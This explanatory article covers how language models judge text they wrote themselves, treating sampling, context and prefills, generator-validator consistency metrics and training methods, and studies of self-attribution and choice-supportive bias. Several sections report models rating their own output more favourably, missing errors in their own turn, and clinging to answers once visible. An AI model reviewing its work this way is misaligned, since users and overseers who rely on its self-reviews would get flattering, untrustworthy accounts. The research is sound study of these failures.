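# Consistency between what a language model writes and how it later judges it

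## What happens when a model judges text it wrote earlier

People use the same large language model to write a text and then to assess it. Consistency is the extent to which the assessment fits the text. The assessment can fit for several reasons, some of which have little to do with how good the text is.

Consistency matters partly because a model's review of its own work may be the only check before that work is used. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gives the examples of coding agents that write a change to a program and then review it, and medical assistants that check whether their own advice left out a safety warning. Consistency also matters to ordinary users, who read a model's answers as opinions. In a real conversation analysed in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a user pastes in a passage and asks, "What's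 your take on the following text?" Someone who gets two incompatible takes from the same model in one afternoon may well wonder whether either answer reflected a view the model held.

### Three questions about one argument

Suppose a user asks a chat model for a short argument that the city should make its buses free. The model writes a paragraph arguing that free buses draw people out of their cars, speed up boarding, and help poorer residents the most. In the same conversation, the user asks how good that argument is, and then whether free bus travel is the right policy. Finally, the user pastes in a paragraph by a newspaper columnist who wants to keep fares, and asks how good that one is.

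A model that writes a paragraph supporting free buses, gives it eight out of ten and then opposes free buses has not contradicted itself. When it marks the paragraph, it is assessing the reasoning, including the premises and gaps, whereas its view of the policy depends on the buses, the lost revenue and what else the money could buy. A good debater can likewise write a strong case for a measure and vote against it. The paragraph alone doesn't show that the model favours free buses either, since it wrote the paragraph on request.

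The model should judge its own paragraph and the columnist's by the same standard. If it marks the columnist down for giving no figures, it should also mark down its own paragraph, which gave none. Treating one more leniently than the other would be inconsistent, even if each mark looked reasonable alone.

Each question needs its own check. Researchers can compare the mark the model gives its own argument with the original request, which was for a good argument. They can compare what the model says about the policy with its answers in conversations where it has written nothing on the subject. To test whether the model applies a common standard, they can keep the text the same and change the apparent author.

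### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. The model writes the argument about buses this way, with each token becoming part of the input for the tokens after it.

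A model's context window is all the text it can take into account when it produces its next word, including the answer so far. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training. The window holds a million tokens in Anthropic's current Claude models and 200,000 in some older ones.

A conversation is also one long text, in which labels mark each message, or turn, as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model. OpenAI (2025) describes the special tokens that do this in its guide to the Harmony format of its gpt-oss models. When a user asks what 2 + 2 is, the model receives an opening marker, the label "user", the question and a closing marker, followed by another opening marker and the label "assistant". The text the model adds after that is the assistant's answer.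 Earlier answers are part of the same text, and each follows its own "assistant" label.

Training determines what the model does with these labels. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which will continue either speaker's lines when given the transcript of a chat. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that during pretraining a model's outputs never come back to it as input, so it has no incentive to recognise any text as its own. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically shape only the assistant's lines, using example answers, human feedback or success at tasks.

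Researchers disagree about how deep that change goes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the assistant as something like a character in a story. In their account, the model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines this one. On that view, asking the model whether free buses are a good idea means asking what the character would answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey suspect that post-training can tie the model more closely to the role. In their experiments, post-trained models predicted the next word with more confidence when they had written the preceding text than when another model had, and base models showed no such difference.

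### Probabilities and chance

Suppose the user asks for a mark out of ten for the bus argument, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 6. The software usually samples the next token, which means it picks one at random according to these probabilities. If the user runs the same request twice, the chance of getting the same mark both times is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46. The two marks will differ more often than not, even though the model, the argument and the question are the same.

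A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the mark. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.5 they become about 0.78 for the 7, 0.20 for the 8 and 0.02 for the 6, and the chance of two matching marks rises to 0.65. As *T* approaches zero, the model gives a 7 practically every time. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, warns that high temperatures can inflate measured inconsistency, because they make the model more likely to choose tokens that it would otherwise rarely produce.

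Entropy puts the spread of the probabilities into one number:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability. In the example it is 0.90 at *T* = 1 and 0.59 at *T* = 0.5. Low entropy means that the model is sure of the next word, which is a weaker thing than being sure that the argument deserves a 7. Perhaps 7 is just the mark that usually follows such a request.

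### What carries over from the writing to the judging

Writing the argument doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the service keeps no record of the conversation by default, so a developer's program sends the whole history again with every new message. When the user asks the model to grade the argument, the model receives the original request, the argument and the new question together.

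The model's internal calculations for any text depend only on that text and what precedes it. If the preceding text is the same, the calculations are essentially the same whether the model wrote the bus paragraph a moment ago or a stranger typed it in. So the model normally has no memory of writing the paragraph beyond what is in the context window, though it may still find clues to who wrote it in the label and the wording.

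Many models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and this reasoning is not always kept for the next turn. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss to drop it once an answer is finished, except around tool calls. Anthropic's newer models keep it by default, while many of its older ones discard it. If a model noted while drafting that its claim about car traffic was shaky, it can take that note into account when it later marks the paragraph, provided the note is still in the context. Otherwise it would have to find the weakness again from the paragraph alone.

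A fresh context is a new conversation with none of the earlier one's history. A researcher copies the bus paragraph into the user's turn and asks for a mark. The model and the paragraph are the same, but the researcher has removed the original request and the label that presented the paragraph as the assistant's. Any systematic difference between the two marks must come from those removals.

Removing a model's earlier answers from its context can improve its later ones. Huang and colleagues show a conversation in which a user asked for code using one method of data analysis and later asked for a different method. With the earlier answer in its context, the model carried over a setting that did not belong in the new code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when that answer was removed.

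For reviewing, the advantage of a fresh context is less certain. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 texts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and had the same model look for them. The score combined the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Reviews in a fresh context scored 28.6%, and a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a gap that could easily be chance. Only a second review in the original conversation did clearly worse, at 21.7%. Even that result calls for caution, because Song's records contain no raw model output and Song left out one run as too doubtful.

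In everyday use, a new chat does not always start with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's release notes, the Claude app's memory across chats is on by default for individual users. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, loads up to 200 lines of notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions, according to its documentation. These memories also reach the model as text in its context, so a user who opens a new chat for an independent opinion of the bus paragraph may bring part of the old conversation into it.

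### Whose words, and in whose turn

A model receives its earlier answers as plain text, so a developer can rewrite them. Anthropic says that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. A researcher could therefore put the columnist's paragraph in the assistant's turn and ask the model how good its argument was.

This makes it possible to vary the origin of a text separately from its place in the conversation, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, do. Text that the judging model itself produced is self-generated, or "on-policy" in the research literature. Text from any other source is supplied, or "off-policy". With the two paragraphs about buses, the combinations look like this:

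| | In an earlier assistant turn | In the user's turn of a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's own paragraph** (self-generated) | An ordinary follow-up: the model marks what it has just written | The user pastes the paragraph in, and nothing shows that the model wrote it |
| **The columnist's paragraph** (supplied) | A prefill: the conversation makes the paragraph look like the model's work | An ordinary request to assess someone else's writing |

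A prefill is text that someone else places in the assistant's turn so that it looks like the model's own output. Anthropic uses the word only for an unfinished assistant message at the end of the conversation, which the model then continues. Its models up to the 4.5 generation accept these prefills, and its later models reject them. The later models still accept invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation, so researchers can run the lower left-hand case on them.

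Khullar and colleagues found that models tended to rate a text more favourably when it appeared in the assistant's turn, and that the effect was strongest for text the model had generated itself. An experiment that uses only text the model didn't write could therefore miss most of the effect. Whose turn the text appears in can also affect whether a model corrects mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors in their own turn that they did correct when the errors came from an outside source, a shortfall that averaged 64.5%.

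### Agreement, correctness and repetition

Novikova and colleagues found no commonly accepted definition of consistency in the literature. The word has at least two meanings, which are easy to confuse with each other and with correctness.

Mancoridis and Hitzig test whether a model's judgement agrees with its own earlier output. They ask a model to produce something with a certain property, then ask the same model whether the result has that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question. Some models that answered the original question correctly failed to choose "none of the above" in their own version. The test needs no outside answer key, so it is easy to run on a large scale.

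Whether a judgment is correct depends on the facts, not on whether it agrees with what the model wrote earlier. Suppose the bus paragraph falsely claims that free travel halves boarding times. A model that later calls the paragraph accurate is consistent, but it repeats the error. A good reviewer would catch the false figure, even though this means disagreeing with its earlier output.

In a medical comparison of ten models, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed mistakes. Within a single model, however, agreement on a medical concept did not predict how prone the model was to mistakes about it. The finding is a correlation, so it gives no reason to think that making a model more consistent would make it worse.

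Repetition means giving the same answer when asked the same question again. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of their tests five times each with identical prompts, and on average 92.3% of a test's runs gave its most common result. A model can repeat itself perfectly without its judgment agreeing with its writing. For example, a model asked to write a strong argument about buses could call that argument weak in all five runs.

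A model can also appear consistent without assessing anything, which is harder to spot than the reverse. If it answered "yes, a strong argument" to everything, its judgments would never vary, and they would match its earlier writing whenever it had been asked for a strong argument. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not yet fully separate such a tendency to say yes from a stable use of concepts.

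## Scoring whether a model's judgements agree with its own output

The simplest score is the percentage of cases in which a model answers yes when asked whether its own text has the requested property, such as arguing for free buses. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) describe this score in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* but reject it because a judge that always answers yes would get 100%.

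Something like this can happen by accident. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, used a version of Li and colleagues' training for agreement on small open models and computed the naive score before and after. Llama-3.2-3B's score on trivia questions rose from 3.3% to 100%. The trained model still got many of the questions wrong, so it must have approved wrong answers as well as right ones. The training data probably encouraged this, because every answer in it was correct and "no" was never the right verdict.

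A bias in the judge can also lower the score. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put 3,394 English questions about legal texts to each of five models, first as a choice between two labels and then as a yes/no question about the first label. All five models rejected the first label more often in the yes/no version, by between 31% and 203%. Braun attributes this to a lean towards the word "no", regardless of its meaning. The counts for another wording make that doubtful. When the question was whether the model *disagreed* with the first label, "no" meant accepting it, and all five models accepted it less often than when they chose between the two labels. A lean towards rejecting statements would fit the English results better. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Either kind of lean would lower a naive agreement score for reasons that have little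 to do with consistency.

### Two ways to stop a constant answer from winning

Li and colleagues add a coin toss so that the judgement that counts as agreement is no longer always the same word. In one version, the coin determines whether the model must write a right answer or a wrong one. The judge is then shown the answer, but not the coin's result, and must call it true or false. It agrees with the writer if it says "true" to an answer meant to be right or "false" to one meant to be wrong. A judge that always says "true" now scores about 50%.

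The other version keeps the request the same but asks the judge to choose between two texts. For example, the model rewrites a sentence to make it funnier. The judge sees the original and the rewrite, labelled A and B in random order, and picks the funnier one. Because the order is random, a judge that always picks A also scores about 50%.

Neither version shows which step went wrong when the model's output and judgement disagree. If the model picks the original as funnier, its own joke may not be funny, or it may be unable to tell which is funnier. One of the tasks gives an equation, such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109, and asks the model to change one number so that the total becomes 52. If the model writes 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which equals 61, a judge is right to reject it, but the score still counts the pair as inconsistent.

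A model that judges better than it writes should often reject its own output, so 100% agreement would be a bad sign for such a model. *UQ* (2025), a study of how models handle unsolved questions, compared how accurately models answered with how accurately they judged another model's answers. The gap between the two tended to widen in more capable models, although the trend became noisier when two more models were included. Stronger answerers were not always stronger judges. OpenAI's o3 judged better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini answered better.

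Li and colleagues applied their repaired scores to six tasks in June 2023. The percentages below are therefore out of date, but the tasks still show what such a test can look like.

| Task | What the model writes | What it then judges | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A right or wrong answer to a sum | Whether the answer is correct | 75.6 | 67.7 | 53.9 |
| Planned arithmetic | An edited equation meant to reach, or miss, a target | Whether the equation holds | 62.0 | 66.0 | 50.2 |
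| Conflicting instructions | A text true to a persona whose beliefs clash with the task | Which of two personas probably wrote it | 52.0 | 79.6 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | A right answer and a misleading one | Which of them is right | 95.3 | 89.6 | 79.9 |
| Style | A rewrite with more of some quality | Whether the rewrite or the original has more | 94.3 | 92.6 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or a harmful reply | Whether the reply is harmful | – | – | 51.6 |
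| **Average** | | | **75.8** | **79.1** | **59.9** |

The GPT models have no score for harmful questions because they returned the same stock reply whatever the input. Their averages therefore cover five tasks, while Alpaca's covers six.

GPT-4 scores below the older GPT-3.5 only because of the task with conflicting instructions. Without that task, it would lead by almost three points. Li and colleagues' example suggests how a model can fail there. The model is told to write as an advocate of gun control and to describe the benefits of the Second Amendment. Its text begins by calling the right to bear arms critical. When shown the text later, the model attributes it to an advocate of the Second Amendment, which is sensible because the text had dropped the gun-control persona.

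### Correcting for guesses

A score of 80% means more on some tests than on others. With two possible answers, a judge that guesses will agree half the time. With four, it will agree a quarter of the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig use a standard correction that puts such tests on one scale:

corrected agreement = (raw agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

The score divides the model's agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Raw agreement of 80% gives a score of (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 on a two-way test and (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.73 on a four-way test. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what guessing would produce, and a negative score means that the model disagreed with itself more often than it would have by guessing.

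The correction lowers the 2023 scores considerably. GPT-4's average falls from 75.8% to 0.52 and Alpaca's from 59.9% to 0.20. GPT-4's score on conflicting instructions falls from 52% to 0.04.

Correcting for chance does not solve the problem of a judge that always answers "yes". If "yes" is the agreeing answer on every item of a two-way test, this judge has a raw agreement of 1, and its corrected score, (1 − 0.50) / 0.50, is also 1. The formula assumes that a judge with no information splits its answers evenly, which a constant judge doesn't do. Solving the problem requires a change to the test itself, such as Li and colleagues' coin toss.

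### Training a model to agree with itself

After measuring the disagreement, Li and colleagues tried to remove it through training. They had Alpaca-30B, an open model, write answers and judge them. They discarded every answer-verdict pair in which the verdict did not match the request, then trained the model on the rest. The trained model produced a new, larger set of agreeing pairs for the next round. No human had to label anything as right or wrong.

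Agreement rose to 85.9% after one round of training, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three. The fairer starting point for comparison is 65.1%, which the untrained model scored when Li and colleagues let it reason step by step through the two arithmetic tasks. The usually quoted figure of 60% is its score without that reasoning. The gain came from filtering out the pairs that disagreed, since training on all the pairs left the score at 63.4%. Agreement also rose from 65.9% to 87.1% on kinds of rewriting that were absent from the training.

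The method is based on the hope that answers are more often right when writer and judge agree. In the trivia task, accuracy was about 10% higher for those answers. Training on them improved accuracy by an average of 14% for writing and 6.5% for judging. When a model started out much better at one of these tasks, it improved mostly at the other. A smaller version of Alpaca became more consistent but sometimes no more accurate, perhaps because its writing and judging agreed on too many wrong answers.

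A model's agreement with itself can evidently keep rising after its accuracy has stopped improving. Between the first round and the third, agreement on planned arithmetic rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, while the share of equations that the model edited correctly fell from 63.1% to 47.5%, barely above its starting value of 44.1%. On plain arithmetic, agreement rose from 82.6% to 96.5%, while the accuracy of the judging fell from 86.9% to 82.9%. Li and colleagues describe performance after the first round as holding steady, which is true of most tasks but not of these two.

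No filter of this kind can catch a mistake that the writer and the judge share. *Too Consistent to Detect*, by Tan, Sun and colleagues, studies a related error, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. These repeated errors do not show the same decline in larger models as errors that vary from sample to sample, which become much rarer, and error-detection methods often miss them.

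### Comparing rankings instead of verdicts

All the scores so far use only answers the model wrote, and reduce each judgement to one of two words. Rodriguez and colleagues think this misses most of what could be compared, because a model also assigns some probability to many answers it never writes, and a judge has to assess answers from elsewhere, including ones it would have been unlikely to write. Their approach, RankAlign, therefore compares writing and judging over a whole set of candidate answers.

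Each candidate gets two numbers. The writing number measures how likely the model is to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal", and the judging number measures how strongly it prefers "yes" to "no" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. Both are log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against, so an even chance is 0. The score is the correlation between the two sets of numbers. It is 1 if they rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

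Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but its probability of writing "mammal" in a sentence about what a poodle is ranked only 554th among the test examples. The mismatch was reversed for olives, where "fruit" was its most likely continuation of a sentence about what olives are, but it answered "no" when asked whether they are fruit.

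Gemma's correlation was 0.76 on the task these examples come from, which is about what kinds of things belong to what categories. Some of that correlation comes from knowing the facts, since a model that knows them will give high numbers to right answers and low numbers to wrong ones both when writing and when judging. The correlation was 0.55 among right answers alone and 0.45 among wrong answers alone. For trivia questions, where the data contained only right answers, it was 0.19.

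RankAlign then trains the model on pairs of questions with their answers. If the model is much more likely to write the first answer than the second, training raises its probability of saying "yes" to the first relative to the second. The loss for a pair is −log σ(*u*₁ − *u*₂), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the log-probabilities of "yes" and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is close to zero once *u*₁ is well above *u*₂. Correlations rose by about 0.32 on average. However, this training makes the model's judgements match what it writes, including its mistakes, and on the category task the judgements became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training the model to write answers that match its judgements raised the correlation less.

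Adding the same amount to every judgement leaves a correlation unchanged, so a judge can't raise this score by becoming readier to say yes to everything. For the same reason, the score doesn't penalise a judge that says no to everything. After training, an instruction-following version of Llama-3.2-3B had a correlation of 0.65 on trivia, up from 0.19, but it leaned towards "no" on every correct answer, where before it had accepted 64% of them. The model had learned to put the answers in the right order, but its yes-or-no verdicts had become useless.

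The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions in the same experiment. On a synonym-choice task, training Gemma on agreeing pairs raised the naive score from 41.5% to 93.4%, while the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

### Right answers that a model would rarely write

A year later, some of the same researchers raised a further difficulty with asking writing and judging to match. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. A good judge should accept both with confidence, but a good writer will use "heart attack" far more often because people do. Similarly, helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but nobody would expect a model asked for an example to name them equally often.

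Their solution is to ask how likely the model would be to write the same answer if someone had asked for a *wrong* one. To see why this helps, imagine an agent that has some degree of confidence *V* that an answer is right. Asked for a right answer, it names only things it takes to be right. The probability that it writes this one is therefore *V* times *a*, where *a* is how readily it names the answer when it takes it to be right. Asked for a wrong answer, it writes this one with probability (1 − *V*) times *b*, where *b* is how readily it names the answer when it takes it to be wrong. Call the two writing probabilities *G* and *G*′. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

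*V* / (1 − *V*) = (*G* / *G*′) × (*b* / *a*).

If the answer is equally common in both cases, *a* and *b* are equal and cancel, so the judge's odds should match *G* / *G*′ rather than *G* alone. Suppose a model writes "helium" with probability 0.4 when asked for a noble gas and 0.004 when asked for something that isn't one. For "oganesson" the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.00001. Helium's *G* is 400 times oganesson's, but *G* / *G*′ is 100 for both, so by the ratio they are equally good answers.

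Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that no one can observe *a* and *b* in a real model, and that language models are not such idealised agents. The correction still often helps in practice. For Gemma-2-9B on a test of following detailed instructions, the correlation between writing and judging was 0.16 with raw probabilities. It rose to 0.25 with the correction just described, and to 0.44 with one that needs less compute and subtracts how likely the text is with no question before it. The model was the same throughout, so part of its apparent inconsistency came from how it was measured. The second correction doesn't always help, though. On a coding test with a larger Gemma model, it lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22.

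Training with the correction built in, a method called FLORA, did better than the earlier approaches on the longer tasks. On the coding test, the correlation reached 0.76, against 0.49 for the paper's version of Li and colleagues' method and 0.41 for RankAlign. RankAlign stayed marginally ahead on categories. Judging accuracy held steady or improved, which suggests that the higher agreement didn't come from making the model a worse judge. But FLORA also trains on examples labelled right or wrong, so it loses the advantage of needing no answer key. The experiments also scored fixed sets of answers, so they don't show that training improves the answer a model would give first.

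### Twelve tests on newer models

The fullest measurements of more recent models come from Mancoridis and Hitzig (June 2026). They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the newest being GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They examined whether a model applies a concept, meaning a reusable idea such as Bayes' rule or drug interaction, in the same way when it writes and when it judges.

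Each test starts from a question in one of five existing benchmarks, which range from general knowledge to finance and medicine. The model names the concept the question depends on in at most three words. It then writes something that uses the concept and judges the result in response to a separate prompt. The judging prompt does not repeat the original instruction, so a model that has written a deliberately bad explanation has to identify the fault from the text. In all, there were 3,951 cases covering 491 concepts.

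The tests fall into three families. The first contains the "none of the above" test and a variant in which the model alters the question so that the neighbouring option becomes correct. In the second, the model answers a question and gives reasons that are sound, wrong or incomplete, as instructed, and then judges them. In the third, the model produces examples, attributes and properties of a concept, some of them deliberately faulty. The model gives yes/no verdicts in the last two families, and the table shows their average chance-corrected agreement across the ten models.

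| The model writes | It then judges whether | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer with sound reasons | Both are right | 0.66 |
| A right answer with wrong reasons | The answer is right and the reasons wrong | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasons | Both are wrong | 0.79 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasons | The reasons are incomplete | −0.08 |
| An example of the concept | It is a valid example | 0.89 |
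| A faulty example | It is an invalid example | 0.67 |
| An example with attributes that fit it | All the attributes fit | 0.78 |
| An example with at least one attribute that doesn't fit | Some attribute doesn't fit | 0.91 |
| A list of examples | All are valid | 0.60 |
| A list of reliable properties | All belong to the concept | 0.77 |

The one negative average comes from models told to leave a gap in their reasoning, which later recognised the gap in only 46% of cases. The wording of the two prompts may partly explain this. The first asks for reasons from which an expert could not be *sure* of the answer. The second counts reasons as incomplete if an expert could not *determine* the answer from them, which is a stricter test. An explanation can leave an expert unsure and still point clearly enough to the right option. A model that followed the first prompt exactly could then answer "no"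 to the second without changing how it interprets incompleteness.

Individual models differ more than the averages suggest. On the "none of the above" test, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.71. For right answers with wrong reasons, GPT-4o agreed with itself every time, while the newer GPT-5's agreement was at chance (−0.05). These differences are large, but smaller ones would mean little because each model had only about 33 cases per test.

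Claude Sonnet 4.5 always confirmed that something was wrong when it had deliberately given an example a wrong attribute, but it also found fault with 61% of the examples in which it had tried to make every attribute fit. Its score for lists of examples was −0.48, so it rejected most of those too. The model may judge strictly, write carelessly, or do some of both, and the score doesn't distinguish between these. Strict judging might be useful for reviewing code.

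Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded cases in which the test made no sense. For instance, if a model got the original multiple-choice question wrong, they did not count its attempt to alter that question. They also excluded cases in which a model declined to write a false explanation, as when GPT-5.2 refused to give a wrong reason for a piece of advice about exercise. The scores therefore cover only questions the models can answer and instructions they are willing to follow.

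The results are fairly stable across repeated runs, though slightly less so than the repeat rate of 92.3% suggests. With five runs and two possible results, the lowest possible rate is 60%, and coin tosses would average 69%. The same correction as before turns 92.3% into about 0.75. Agreement was more stable than disagreement (93.3% against 87.6%), and the test with incomplete reasons was among the least stable.

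This suite still has the problem described at the start of this section. The answer counted as consistent is "yes" on all ten tests in the table, so a judge that always said yes would get a perfect score on each one, both before and after the correction for chance. This supports Mancoridis and Hitzig's own caveat about a tendency to say yes.

The tests guard against a bias towards approving of everything. "Yes" means that the text is sound in half of them and flawed in the other half, so a judge that approved of everything would say yes to the first half and no to the second, and would score zero. The tests don't rule out a bias towards the word "yes" itself. The results for incomplete reasons show that the models clearly don't say yes to everything, but a moderate bias could still raise some models' scores above others'. Asking the reverse question half the time ("Is the reasoning complete?")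 would expose it.

### Models that agree with themselves more also repeat more medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether more consistent models are also more reliable, which would be a reason to use these scores to choose a model. They used 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations. In one, a patient with known heart disease reported chest tightness. The model discussed anxiety at length and mentioned emergency care only as something to seek if things got worse.

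For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers calculated how many of the confirmed mistakes the model repeated. They compared this with the model's agreement score for the same concept, controlling for its accuracy on medical exam questions. The comparison excludes Gemini 3 Pro because the service was discontinued, which left nine models and 440 model-concept pairs.

The coefficient linking higher agreement to more mistakes was 1.116 in log-odds. This means that if one model's agreement score is 0.3 higher than another's, its odds of repeating a mistake are about 40% higher. The result is statistically significant, with a p-value below one in a million when results are grouped only by concept, and 0.036 when results from the same model are also treated as correlated. The second p-value is the appropriate one because the finding rests on differences among nine models.

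When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model only with itself, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (*p* = 0.66), which is indistinguishable from zero. If agreement caused mistakes, one would expect some association to remain in this comparison. More likely, the models differ in some general way that affects both agreement and mistakes.

Much of the link also comes from the test with incomplete reasons. Without it, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and is no longer significant on the more cautious calculation (*p* = 0.24). A model scores well on this test by noticing that its reasons are incomplete. Mancoridis and Hitzig see a parallel with the medical mistakes, many of which are omissions, where the model gives broadly correct advice but leaves out a warning. But the models that noticed more gaps in the test would then be the ones that left more out when talking to patients, which is hard to explain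 as a failure to see omissions.

A general tendency to say yes would raise a model's score on this test, as on the other nine. The medical data are not enough to determine whether the same tendency also makes a model agree with a patient who attributes chest tightness to anxiety.

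## How a visible earlier answer affects the next answer

A model can give the same answer twice because it works the question out the same way each time, or because its first answer is still in the context when it gives the second. If the first answer was visible, agreement is weak evidence that the model would have reached it again without seeing it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these causes in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* by asking a model the same question twice and showing it the first answer only half the time.

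### Hiding a model's answer from it

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, was asked 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities. The options for each were the true latitude and a wrong one 50% higher or lower. For Ban Pa Sak, they were 16.8 and 25.3. Gemma had to reply with a letter in a fixed format, which left no room for written reasoning. It got about three-quarters of such questions right.

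Kumaran and colleagues flattened the model's raw probabilities for the answer letters with a temperature of 3.3, then took each letter's probability as the model's confidence in that option. They chose the temperature using 40,000 other questions, so that answers given with a confidence of 0.8, for example, would be right about 80% of the time.

The second prompt repeated the question. It either showed Gemma's first answer as an earlier assistant turn ("My answer is b") or had "xx" in place of the letter. It then gave advice attributed to another language model, which agreed with Gemma's answer, opposed it, or had "xx" in place of the letter. This adviser did not exist, and the researchers wrote the advice to fit each condition. The prompt also stated how often the adviser was right, using one of six levels from 50% to 100%. Gemma could then keep its answer or change it. Combining the two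 ways of displaying the answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy gave 36 versions of each question.

A model has no memory of its earlier answer outside its context, so the researchers could record Gemma's confidence and then ask again as if for the first time. Psychologists can't do this with people, because a person who has just chosen 25.3 remembers choosing it, and being asked to rate their confidence makes the choice more memorable.

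### Fewer changes and more confidence

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, showing the first answer lowered the rate from 85.0% to 39.2%. With agreeing advice or none, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Without advice, it changed a hidden answer about 12% of the time, because of chance in picking the letter and small differences between the prompts.

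Seeing the earlier answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21. Psychologists call it choice-supportive bias when people become more confident in an option because they have already chosen it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* had already found signs of this bias in tests on 19 models.

The rise in confidence is tied to the fall in changes, because Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of a letter after the words "My final answer is:". Anything that makes Gemma more likely to repeat "b" will raise that probability, whether or not the model has become more certain about the latitude.

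Asking about confidence separately gives better evidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models a question and one of its four possible answers, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's message. They measured each model's confidence in three ways: the probability it gave to the answer being true, a percentage it stated, and a rating from "very low" to "very high". Average confidence was 16, 18 and 27 points higher, respectively, when the answer was in the assistant's turn. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The models were not choosing between letters, so repeating a letter can't explain these results.

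Part of the difference may come from the wording, though, because the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models hold on to a position more when the prompt calls it their own past judgement. It also found that this effect depends on the word "your" and that newer models show it much less.

### How far advice should move confidence

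Advice gives a model a good reason to change its mind, and Bayes' rule determines how good. Suppose Gemma has a confidence of 0.80 in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. If b is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.30. If a is correct, the adviser is right, which has a probability of 0.70. The new confidence in b should therefore be

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

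The advice should lower confidence by 0.17, and b is still the better choice. If the same adviser had agreed, confidence should have risen to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows when the advice opposed that answer, and 1.10 times as much when the advice agreed. In this example, opposing advice would lower its confidence in b from 0.80 to about 0.37, so it would switch to a, while agreeing advice would raise its confidence to about 0.91. The 2.58 ratio is only a rough guide to any single case because it is an average over advisers of different accuracy. If an adviser who is always right opposes b, confidence in b should fall to zero, and no model can go lower than that.

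Under Bayes' rule, a model should change its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. The table compares the adviser's accuracy with the confidence above which Gemma switched less than half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed to keep the answer under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
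| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the adviser is right half the time, so its advice is as informative as a coin toss. Gemma still usually gave up its answers, even when its confidence in them was as high as 0.75.

This use of Bayes' rule assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of Gemma's. The prompt described an adviser with the same training data, so the two models would probably share some mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. But shared mistakes cannot explain the first row, because they would not make an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss worth following.

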